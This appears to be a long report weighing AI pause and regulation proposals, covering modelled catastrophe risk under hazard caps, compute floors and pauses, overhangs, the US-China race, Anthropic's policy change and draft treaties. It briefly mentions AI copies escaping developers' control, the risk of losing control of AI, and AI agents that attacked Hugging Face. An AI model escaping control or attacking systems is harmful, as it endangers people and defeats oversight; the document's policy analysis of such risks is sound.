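The lag on research models does more harm, raising the chance by 16.8 points to about 92 per cent. It slows research most when models are improving fastest, so the extra months come near the end, when state hazard is highest. To cause a full year's delay, the lag has to be 21 months, much longer than the nine the AI Futures Project suggests. Moving compute from customers to safety research has no effect on the risk here, because capability research continues at the same speed.

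A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. The developer's compute grows during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This speed helps only if it doesn't make each step more dangerous. A similar pause starting in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

The assumption that safety research is completely useless is extreme. Compute floors still raise the risk by 4.6 points if safety research is a hundredth as productive as the fitted value, but they lower it by 15.3 points if it is a quarter as productive. They stop being harmful somewhere between those values, so they can backfire only if safety research works very badly.

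### Limiting danger and delay together

Regulators may want to promise both a cap on hazard and a limit on delay, so that a rival doesn't overtake the developers they regulate. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. In Gan's model, therefore, no stage of development may arrive more than twelve months late. The cap on hazard is about 4.9 per cent a month across three companies, or 1.6 per cent each.

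Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times that cap, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip used for safety research, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The delay limit allows 30 months, 18 for the normal takeoff and 12 extra. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the fitted value, no rule can meet both the hazard cap and the delay limit. The real threshold would be higher, because developing the final model also takes compute.

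If a regulator kept the cap anyway, the delays would be much longer. Gan finds that the simulated cap would delay development by 25 months at half the fitted productivity and by 52 months at a quarter of it.

One plan does keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first twelve months, then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total and nearly all the rest can stay in safety research. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. At the fitted productivity it is 2 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

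Under the plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. A developer that depends on sales and investors probably couldn't survive that without public money. Gan also describes a less disruptive version, in which customers get 39 per cent of compute after 7.5 months of learning. They would lose only 4.1 per cent of the value of five years' services, and an 8 per cent risk would remain, but this version requires research to be at least as productive as the fitted value.

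For values between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any plan would work. A plan that stays within the cap can still be dangerous. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month for all 30 months would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than going at full speed in the main scenario. The learn-first plan does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the cap most of the time.

### Which rules are robust?

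Gan compared six rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. In some, research is more or less productive than in the main scenario, or becomes more productive as AI improves. In others, knowledge loses half its value, safety work also advances capabilities, or danger continues after the takeoff. The safety floor causes no delay, while the other five rules delay development by up to a year. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

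| Rule | Least favourable case | Most favourable case | Cases in which risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | −20.8 | −67.8 | None |
| Compute floors for customers and safety research | −15.3 | −70.9 | None |
| Safety floor: compute moves from customers to safety research | −7.4 | −43.7 | None |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −6.4 | −16.7 | None |
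| Lag on the models used for AI research | +12.1 | −36.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Cap on hazard | +24.5 | −73.7 | 4 of 10 |

The rules that put more compute into safety research early lower the risk every time. A pause that sends all compute to customers does too, but by much less, so a government that wanted a pause would do better to let safety researchers use the spare compute. These results slightly overstate the benefit of both kinds of pause, because Gan gave each one its best starting date, which a real regulator wouldn't know.

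The cap on hazard lowers the risk more than any other rule when safety research becomes more productive with more compute. But when research is weak, the developer has to slow down so much near the end that it spends many extra months just below the cap, which adds up to more danger than passing through quickly. The cap also does badly when a fifth of safety compute advances capabilities. This is a problem because safety and capability research overlap so much.

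Part of this result comes from how Gan simulates the cap. The simulated developer responds by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety research. It can't take compute from customers. It also can't switch to a safer design or withdraw a dangerous model, which are among the AI Futures Project's main reasons for wanting a cap.

The comparison also depends on what stays fixed when research becomes less productive. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 per cent, so it pairs less productive research with less dangerous AI. Under that assumption, one fixed cap raises the risk to 81.6 per cent at half the fitted productivity. If the AI is instead as dangerous as in the main scenario, full speed carries a 93.5 per cent risk at the same productivity, and the cap lowers it to 88.1 per cent. This seems the more natural comparison for someone who doubts how productive the research is but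 not how dangerous the AI is. Even then, at a quarter of the fitted productivity, the cap raises the risk slightly, from 97.9 to 98.6 per cent.

### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, or knows how to convert benchmark results like those of Chen and colleagues into a monthly chance of losing control of AI.

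Bostrom's assumptions suggest that Gan's fitted value may be optimistic. That value means removing about 64 per cent of later hazard in a year. Bostrom's safety windfall exceeds that pace only in its first weeks or months. The rate then drops to 25 per cent a year, which would be a little over a quarter of the fitted value and well below the 0.57 that a joint promise requires. The two models aren't strictly comparable, and Bostrom's rates are guesses too, but someone who finds them plausible should prefer compute floors or an early pause with safety research to a hazard cap.

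Early knowledge may also be less useful later. If half of it is lost by the end of the takeoff, the learn-first plan needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, rather than 0.69 times. This is a serious worry for anyone who doubts that methods developed on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

Other assumptions matter less. Gan notes that many forecasters put the risk far below 75 per cent, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69, provided the regulator tightens the cap in proportion. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59. With the longer takeoff, compute floors combined with useless research raise the risk by only 1.7 points, but the lag still raises it by 14.5. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and has no competitors,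 though a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adds rivals.

In all these calculations, the latest model stays in use during a slowdown, and its state hazard depends only on its capability and on what researchers have learned. A government could lower that hazard directly by restricting who may use the most capable systems, or by making a developer switch one off. Customers would lose some services, but slowing down late would become less dangerous. Neither measure would help much if copies had already escaped the developer's control.

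## Would AI capabilities jump when a pause ends?

A ban on training frontier models doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. If the new chips and methods go unused during a pause, developers can apply them all at once when it ends, and AI may then improve much faster than it would have without the pause. This unused reserve is called an overhang. Belrose expected it to add more danger than the extra alignment research done during the pause would remove, unless governments carried out the pause perfectly.

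### What builds up

An overhang can build up during a pause in four ways. Chips get cheaper, so the same budget buys more compute. The stock of chips grows as factories keep making them. Algorithms improve, so a given amount of compute produces a stronger model. Investors or governments may also become willing to spend more on a single training run.

Belrose's 2023 calculation covered only the price of chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, it would double four times, giving developers 16 times as much compute for their money. After twenty years, they would get 256 times as much.

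The compute that developers use has grown far faster. Gan's doubling time of six months is in line with a 2022 estimate for training machine-learning models since the early 2010s. At that rate, compute would grow about a millionfold in ten years. Most of the difference comes from higher spending. On Belrose's trend, cheaper chips increase the compute that a fixed budget buys by about 32 per cent a year, so developers must also roughly triple their spending each year for compute to quadruple. The size of an overhang therefore depends mostly on whether companies keep buying chips that they can't use for frontier training.

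The effects of the four sources also multiply. One critic of pauses supposed that over three years chips would become 64 times better for the money, algorithms would also improve 64-fold, and the largest training budget would double every year. Together, these would make the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times larger. The figure for chips looks much too high, since Belrose's trend gives only a 2.3-fold improvement in three years.

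Whether better algorithms add to the overhang depends on what the pause forbids. If it only limits the largest training runs, researchers can keep testing ideas on small models. Some of the gains would reach users before the pause ended, because existing models do better with enough compute to draft several answers and check them. The jump at the end would then be less of a surprise, but capabilities would keep rising during the pause.

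### A worked example

If compute doubles every six months during a twelve-month pause, the developer restarts with four times as much. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, because adding chips brings diminishing returns. Research therefore resumes at twice its pre-pause speed.

The developer makes up only part of the lost time. In Gan's main scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months, because the takeoff itself shrinks to about 11 months. The upper half of the capability range, which accounts for three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

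Longer pauses could compress the takeoff much more. The table applies Gan's equations to pauses of different lengths at the start of the takeoff. In one column, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. In the other, developers buy no extra chips during the pause, and only the price of computing falls, at Belrose's rate. In both, compute doubles every six months once development resumes.

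| Length of pause | Takeoff afterwards if compute keeps doubling | Takeoff afterwards if only prices improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 16.5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 15.1 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 11.2 months |

These figures account only for compute. Research also needs skilled people, data and experiments that must be run in sequence, so the one-month takeoff after a five-year pause is not a precise forecast. But better algorithms and a rush of new investment could make the jump larger than the table shows.

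### Why a jump would be dangerous

After a jump, developers have less time to notice and correct a failure before they move on to a stronger system. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) adds that society would have less time to get used to each level of capability. People who have dealt with scams or cyberattacks by a weak system can prepare for a stronger one, but after a jump they may face the stronger one first.

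Gradual progress also gives developers better tools for oversight. Belrose points out that they can use well-tested AIs from one generation to help align the next, which is only modestly more powerful. After a jump, the new system might be far more capable than any tested AI available to check it.

As soon as training ends, the computer that trained a model can also run many copies of it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that a training run with 100 times the budget produces a model ten times larger, and that the same computer can run ten times as many copies. If the model is good enough to do AI research, those copies can immediately look for better algorithms.

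That model measures spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency on logarithmic scales and adds them to get capability. An explosive takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back software while spending and hardware continue to grow, more software improvements remain undiscovered when the takeoff begins. AI systems doing research can then find them quickly. In one simulation, tripling the growth rate of spending before the takeoff raises the takeoff's top speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year if the number of AI copies makes no difference, and from 24 to 52 if it does.

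The model's author chose many of the inputs arbitrarily and offers these speeds only as illustrations. A commenter objected that the model treats the amount of money waiting to be spent as constant, though it doubles every couple of years as the world buys more AI chips. This growth would make early spending more useful. Still, the model gives a reason to be wary of restricting research into algorithms while chip production continues. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would restrict both.

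Defenders of pauses reply that a pause still gains time even if capabilities jump when it ends. In the one-year example, safety researchers have about 23 months before the end of the takeoff instead of 18, but they have almost seven fewer months to work with models stronger than those that existed when the pause began. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much they can learn from existing models. They also lose less time with advanced models if the takeoff would have been very fast without a pause.

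### Would companies keep buying chips?

The overhang argument assumes that chips keep improving and accumulating at the usual pace even when companies can't use them to train stronger models. Defenders of pauses doubt this. AI developers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on frontier training would reduce the incentive to design better chips and build more factories. Manufacturers were unwilling or unable to build enough chips even during the AI boom, and they would probably be more cautious if their best customers might stop buying.

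But developers also need chips to serve customers, and chip makers also sell chips for gaming and scientific computing. Demand could keep rising during a pause as people find new uses for existing models. If a government lets companies use all their compute to serve customers, they can more easily afford the pause, but they also have a reason to keep buying chips that they can later use for training.

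Investment might take time to recover after a pause. AI Impacts argues that new technologies depend on hype to attract investors and talented workers. After even a temporary ban, investors would know that governments might stop the technology again. Capital could return quickly, but researchers who had moved to other fields might not. This effect would be weak if the pause were short and everyone expected it to end on time, because few people would change careers.

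### The search for precedents

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies, using a database with 135 entries and its own 21 case studies of technological progress. Its researcher examined several hundred graphs and found none that clearly showed a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of growth back towards the trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and after 1958 private buyers could get them more easily. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people were spending money on record-breaking cars, and someone might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

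Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but engineers had simply run into technical problems and then solved them. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while producers abroad kept working and industry in general improved. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in the cost of production. (AI Impacts found no reliable data on the cost itself.)

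A reader of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The treaties limited battleship construction while aircraft kept improving, and during the Second World War the United States increased its aircraft carrier strength about eightfold, by the reader's count. The researcher found the available figures for naval tonnage too unreliable to use. He also thought that the size of a navy depended mainly on the international situation. Another commenter agreed that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and said it would not have had more than thirty in 1945 without either the treaties or the war.

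That explanation makes the case a poor example of a purely technical overhang. The case is still relevant because a pause on AI might also end in a conflict or a broken agreement, and governments would then spend as much as they could on the best technology available.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhangs are so rare: governments seldom lift a ban completely, hype fades during a ban, and demand for the inputs falls. It concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead. It compares AI to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s before stricter safety rules raised the cost of building reactors. Supporters of looser rules hope to return costs to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall immediately to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

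The search covered several hundred graphs, but few of them are real tests, because most technologies never paused for outside reasons and then fully restarted. AI may also differ from most of these technologies. One reader told AI Impacts that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Another pointed out that AI researchers have often beaten records soon after better hardware let them run algorithms that had been too demanding. Land speed records fit this explanation quite well, because they depended on engines that other people were still improving.

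### Preventing the jump

The most direct way to limit a jump would be to include chips in the pause, by limiting production of the most advanced ones or delaying new factories. Making up the lost output afterwards would take longer than adopting a new algorithm. Belrose thought restricting chips would be politically much harder than restricting software, because so many other industries need the same chips. A limit that covered only chips for AI data centres would affect fewer industries, but manufacturers could still use sales to the others to pay for better designs.

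Limiting chips would also help guard against cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on treaties, Gan (2026) calculates that over a two-year pause, growing compute could cut the time a rival needs to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to 5.7.

Governments could instead lift the restrictions in stages. Gan's learn-first plan limits capability research after the pause to an eighth of the developer's compute, which can prevent a jump by keeping development at its original pace.

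Belrose had two doubts about a gradual release. The first was that the compute available for training would still grow faster during the release than it would have without a pause. A fixed share like the one above avoids this, but it has to stay in force for the whole takeoff. Her second doubt, which is harder to answer, was that governments would come under pressure to lift the restrictions quickly as countries outside the pause caught up, and might abandon the schedule just when the jump would be largest.

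### When catching up lowers the risk

In Gan's model, an overhang can even lower the risk. Because of the overhang, a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but catching up afterwards removes 0.201.

A later pause helps less, and one that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the early pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and a pause raises the risk if it begins in month 30 or later.

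These results assume that step hazard is proportional to speed, so rushing adds nothing to the danger of the whole advance. That assumption removes the main reason to fear an overhang, which is that people make more mistakes when they have less time. By Gan's numbers, the 4.7-point benefit would disappear if catching up made the steps about a quarter more dangerous on average. The developer would be moving about 40 per cent faster than normal, on an average that gives more weight to the more dangerous levels. If the danger of each step rose in proportion to the speed, the same pause would instead raise the chance of catastrophe by nearly three points.

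The assumption looks even less plausible for longer pauses. If compute kept doubling throughout a five-year pause and researchers learned nothing, the same equations would give a chance of catastrophe about 16 percentage points lower, because the developer would then go through the whole takeoff in a month.

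## Does restraint by some hand the lead to the less careful?

Most of the calculations so far leave out competitors, but a restriction rarely binds every developer. If the developers who obey it are also the most careful, it may leave the most dangerous work to less careful ones.

A voluntary pause stops only the developers who are worried enough to volunteer. A national law stops those within its reach, but a company that objects strongly enough can move abroad. A ban leaves the work to people willing to break the law, who will hide it from outside safety researchers and the authorities. Frontier training needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide or move quickly, so for now hidden work is a more serious problem in research on algorithms and small models.

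The same thing can happen between countries. If the leader pauses and its rival doesn't, the rival eventually overtakes it. Bostrom expects that without tight global enforcement, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes.

### The argument in Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, American officials used the rivalry with China to reject calls for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead. President Trump said the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way",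 as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

Losing a competitive edge is a disadvantage, but restraint backfires only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one. Amodei makes that stronger claim, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too.

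The Chinese government dismissed the calls. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper the global governance of AI, and asked all parties to promote its open and inclusive development. The experts Qi interviewed thought the American companies wanted to protect their lead. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," said Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking in the United States and called for coordination between major economies.

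State media chose these experts, so their views are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept in a negotiation. But their suspicion has a basis in Amodei's plan, which combines slower American development with tighter controls on chip exports to China. The plan also calls for action against Chinese companies that he accuses of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American models. These measures could give the United States more time to pause safely, but they make it easier for China to see the pause as part of a plan to contain the country.

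### How far behind are the followers?

The best recent measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the gap at about three months.

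The gap is larger for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture, a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier on short cyber tasks, and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best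 open-weight model when it was released.

None of these figures is a direct comparison of China and the United States, but they come close because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, but a percentage difference in scores can't be converted directly into months. The measurements also leave out unreleased models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller.

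### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

If the leader stopped, a rival six months behind could take longer than six months to catch up. The rival may be keeping pace largely by learning from the leader, through published research, former employees, theft or distillation. This spread of methods is called diffusion. Once the leader halts, the rival has less and less left to copy.

Gan includes this effect in a model with two countries. The follower develops AI as fast as it can, whatever the leader does, and its capability grows each month by

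own research + *δ* × gap,

where the gap is the difference in capability between the two countries and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, about 10.6 per cent in the main scenario. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion provides 81 per cent of its initial progress. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

If the follower's own research goes at a constant speed, there is a simple formula for the ratio of catch-up time to lead:

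(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader halts. When diffusion provides about 80 per cent of progress, *u* is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2. A follower six months behind starts by closing a sixth of the gap per month. Once it has closed half the gap, it moves at only 60 per cent of its starting speed, and just before it catches up it moves at 20 per cent.

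The AI Futures Project suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12. Gan got the 81 per cent by calculating how much diffusion would be needed for a six-month lead to fit that catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. If the lead is the four months that Epoch measured, and diffusion still provides about 80 per cent of the follower's progress, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of only eight months.

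The follower in the model also does very little research of its own, only as much as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. In Gan's model, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about a third as fast. If it started six months behind and kept pace until the halt, it would catch up in roughly eight or nine months.

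Competing American companies may be more evenly matched. In the same model, a follower with as much compute as the leader makes up a six-month gap in 4.4 months without copying anything. A company that pauses alone therefore probably has much less time before rivals catch up than a country that pauses all its companies together.

A leader can also slow down without stopping and still stay ahead, as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, because a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy. In the main scenario, keeping that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the lead shrinks almost to nothing, and the takeoff lasts 47 months. Even if the leader uses a quarter of its compute for safety research, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 67 per cent, and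 nearly all of that risk comes from the follower's AI.

### When a domestic rule raises the world's risk

Gan tested several American-style rules while the follower kept racing. The table shows the percentage chance of a global catastrophe. In the first two columns of figures, all danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. In the last column, each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff.

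| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part caused by the follower's AI | Global risk if both carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety research | 29 | 10 | 94 |
| Compute floors: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 31 | 86 |
| Safety floor: 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57 | 16 | 99 |
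| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 18 | 96 |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 87 | 36 | 97 |
| Cap on hazard | 97 | 47 | 99 |

The last two rules backfire because they slow the leader late in its takeoff. The follower can then come close to it, and the world spends extra months with two highly dangerous systems in use. A regulator who looked only at domestic companies would still approve of both rules. If the follower is ignored, the cap lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68.

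A twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff works much better, because AI in both countries is still relatively weak. The follower catches up slowly as it runs out of methods to copy. By the time it draws level, the leader has a year's extra safety knowledge and four times as much compute, so the leader pulls ahead again and finishes first. The global risk falls from 80 to 29 per cent. If the takeoff would normally last 36 months, the best time to pause is month 14.8, which cuts the risk from 87 to 49 per cent.

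In this model, a pause by the leading country also slows its rival, because most of the rival's progress depends on the leader's. The rival would slow less if it relied mainly on its own research. Opponents of unilateral restraint often assume instead that the rival will continue at its old speed.

The 29 per cent figure holds only if the leader's victory ends the danger from the follower's AI. Gan mentions a "defensive intervention" as one way this could happen but doesn't explain how it would work. Stopping another nuclear power's AI programme might start a war. If the follower carries on, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

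In that harder case, the follower's safety research matters much more. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's at full speed. If it grows equally fast, the leader's pause reduces the risk from 94 to 62 per cent. If the follower keeps its slower research but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause reduces the risk from 94 to 47 per cent. In a race at full speed, more careful development by the follower helps only slightly, because neither country has enough time to learn.

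A paused leader should therefore publish its safety research, even if it doesn't trust its rival, and protect its other methods. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months in the main scenario. The leader could then pause for longer, which would lower the risk from 29 to 18 per cent if the first to finish ends the danger. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as limits on its hardware might do, would lower the risk to 24 per cent. Gan doesn't include the cost of these measures. Safety and capability research also overlap, so it may be hard to share one without the other.

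### Spending a lead on safety

Bostrom finds one kind of voluntary pause relatively attractive, in which the front-runner uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. He thinks that if the case for caution is strong, the next developer to catch up might extend the pause by also agreeing to stop, perhaps with encouragement from its government.

This answers part of the selection argument, because the careful developer pauses only while it is ahead. But it needs to know how far ahead it is, and Bostrom says it is currently unclear who is leading. It also has to resume before it loses that lead, which will be hard if its tests are still finding problems. In Gan's model, the late pause Bostrom recommends also gives up the main advantage of an early one, unless the safety windfall is very large.

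Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires for more dangerous models. The policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

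The change follows the selection argument. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, stopping while they continue could leave the frontier to developers who take more risks. The change also fits Bostrom's advice, since a company without a lead has no spare time in which to pause. But any company can make this argument, and most will believe they are more careful than their rivals. When several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even though they are most tempted to cut corners on safety in such a race.

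The old promise also gave competitors and regulators something to hold the company to. Anthropic has since delayed a training run anyway, but at its own discretion. The new condition would do less harm if Anthropic also promised to stop whenever its main competitors did, because the argument for continuing depends on those competitors refusing to stop.

### Is the rival less careful, and how much does it matter?

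Suppose only the first developer to complete the takeoff can cause a catastrophe. Let *c* be the risk if the present leader finishes first, *r* the risk if its rival does, and *q* the chance that the rival finishes first. The total risk is

(1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *r*.

In a hypothetical example, a leader that hurries has a 20 per cent risk and an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. Slowing down halves its risk to 10 per cent but lowers its chance of winning to 60 per cent. If the rival's risk is 30 per cent, the slowdown reduces the total risk from 22 to 18 per cent. If the rival's risk is 50 per cent, the slowdown leaves the total risk unchanged, and above 50 per cent it increases the total.

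So in this example, restraint backfires only if the rival is much more dangerous than the leader. Some evidence suggests that followers take less care. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open-weight models have fallen behind on safety, and notes that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly don't cover them. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't take it back. But this is mainly evidence about open release, and a Chinese company or government might handle a much more dangerous system differently.

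The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. One incident isn't enough to show which country is more careful, but it is a reason not to assume that the leader is.

How much it matters who builds superintelligence first also depends on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares put both *c* and *r* close to 100 per cent, so in their view it hardly matters who builds it first, and only slowing everyone down would help. The selection argument is strongest for people who, like Amodei, are optimistic about what careful developers can achieve.

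Some people also fear what a rival would do with AI that obeys it. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. American policy under President Biden partly reflected a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For someone who shares that belief and regards permanent authoritarian rule as a catastrophe, *r* includes the chance that the rival's AI works as intended. If the first country would gain only a temporary advantage, coming second is less bad and there is more reason to accept a slower pace.

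These concerns don't apply equally to every restriction. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the specific safety measures people are asking for would affect the race with China by only 1 or 2 per cent, which is small next to a tenfold advantage in compute. The estimate doesn't cover a full pause, but most people who want one want China to join it, and the campaign group Pause AI is mainly asking for an international treaty.

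## Could an international pause hold, and what happens if someone cheats?

If the United States and China paused together, neither would fall behind the other by stopping. But they don't trust each other, so each would want proof that the other had stopped, and enough warning to respond if it hadn't.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) turn a demand much like Yudkowsky's into specific rules in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. The researchers estimate that a pact binding only those two would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

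The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This is a low limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller ones freely. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

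To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the monitoring.

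The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They justify the ban with an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, which makes them easier to track.

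Regulators could also keep lowering the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing so whenever a new model needs less compute to match an older one. That would deal with gradual progress, but a breakthrough could come too suddenly for the limit to keep up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If the limit kept falling, it would also eventually cover ordinary consumer computers.

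Punishments would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to disrupt the forbidden work. Such enforcement is easier to imagine against a small country than against the United States or China, which would run the agreement. If one of those two cheated, the main deterrent would be the other's response.

The pause would last until alignment researchers had years of proven success, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that it would end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and give governments powers they could abuse.

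### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a shorter halt that starts later. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Larsen says development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

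The pause comes late so that AI systems as capable as the best human scientists can work on alignment, locked inside secure data centres. Scher and colleagues would rather stop before anyone trains such systems, because once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control its everyday use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. They also expect more chips and secret facilities to exist by then.

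Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, each country would send auditors to the other's chip factories and data centres. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to sites that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. The equipment for monitoring the sites would take a year or two to develop.

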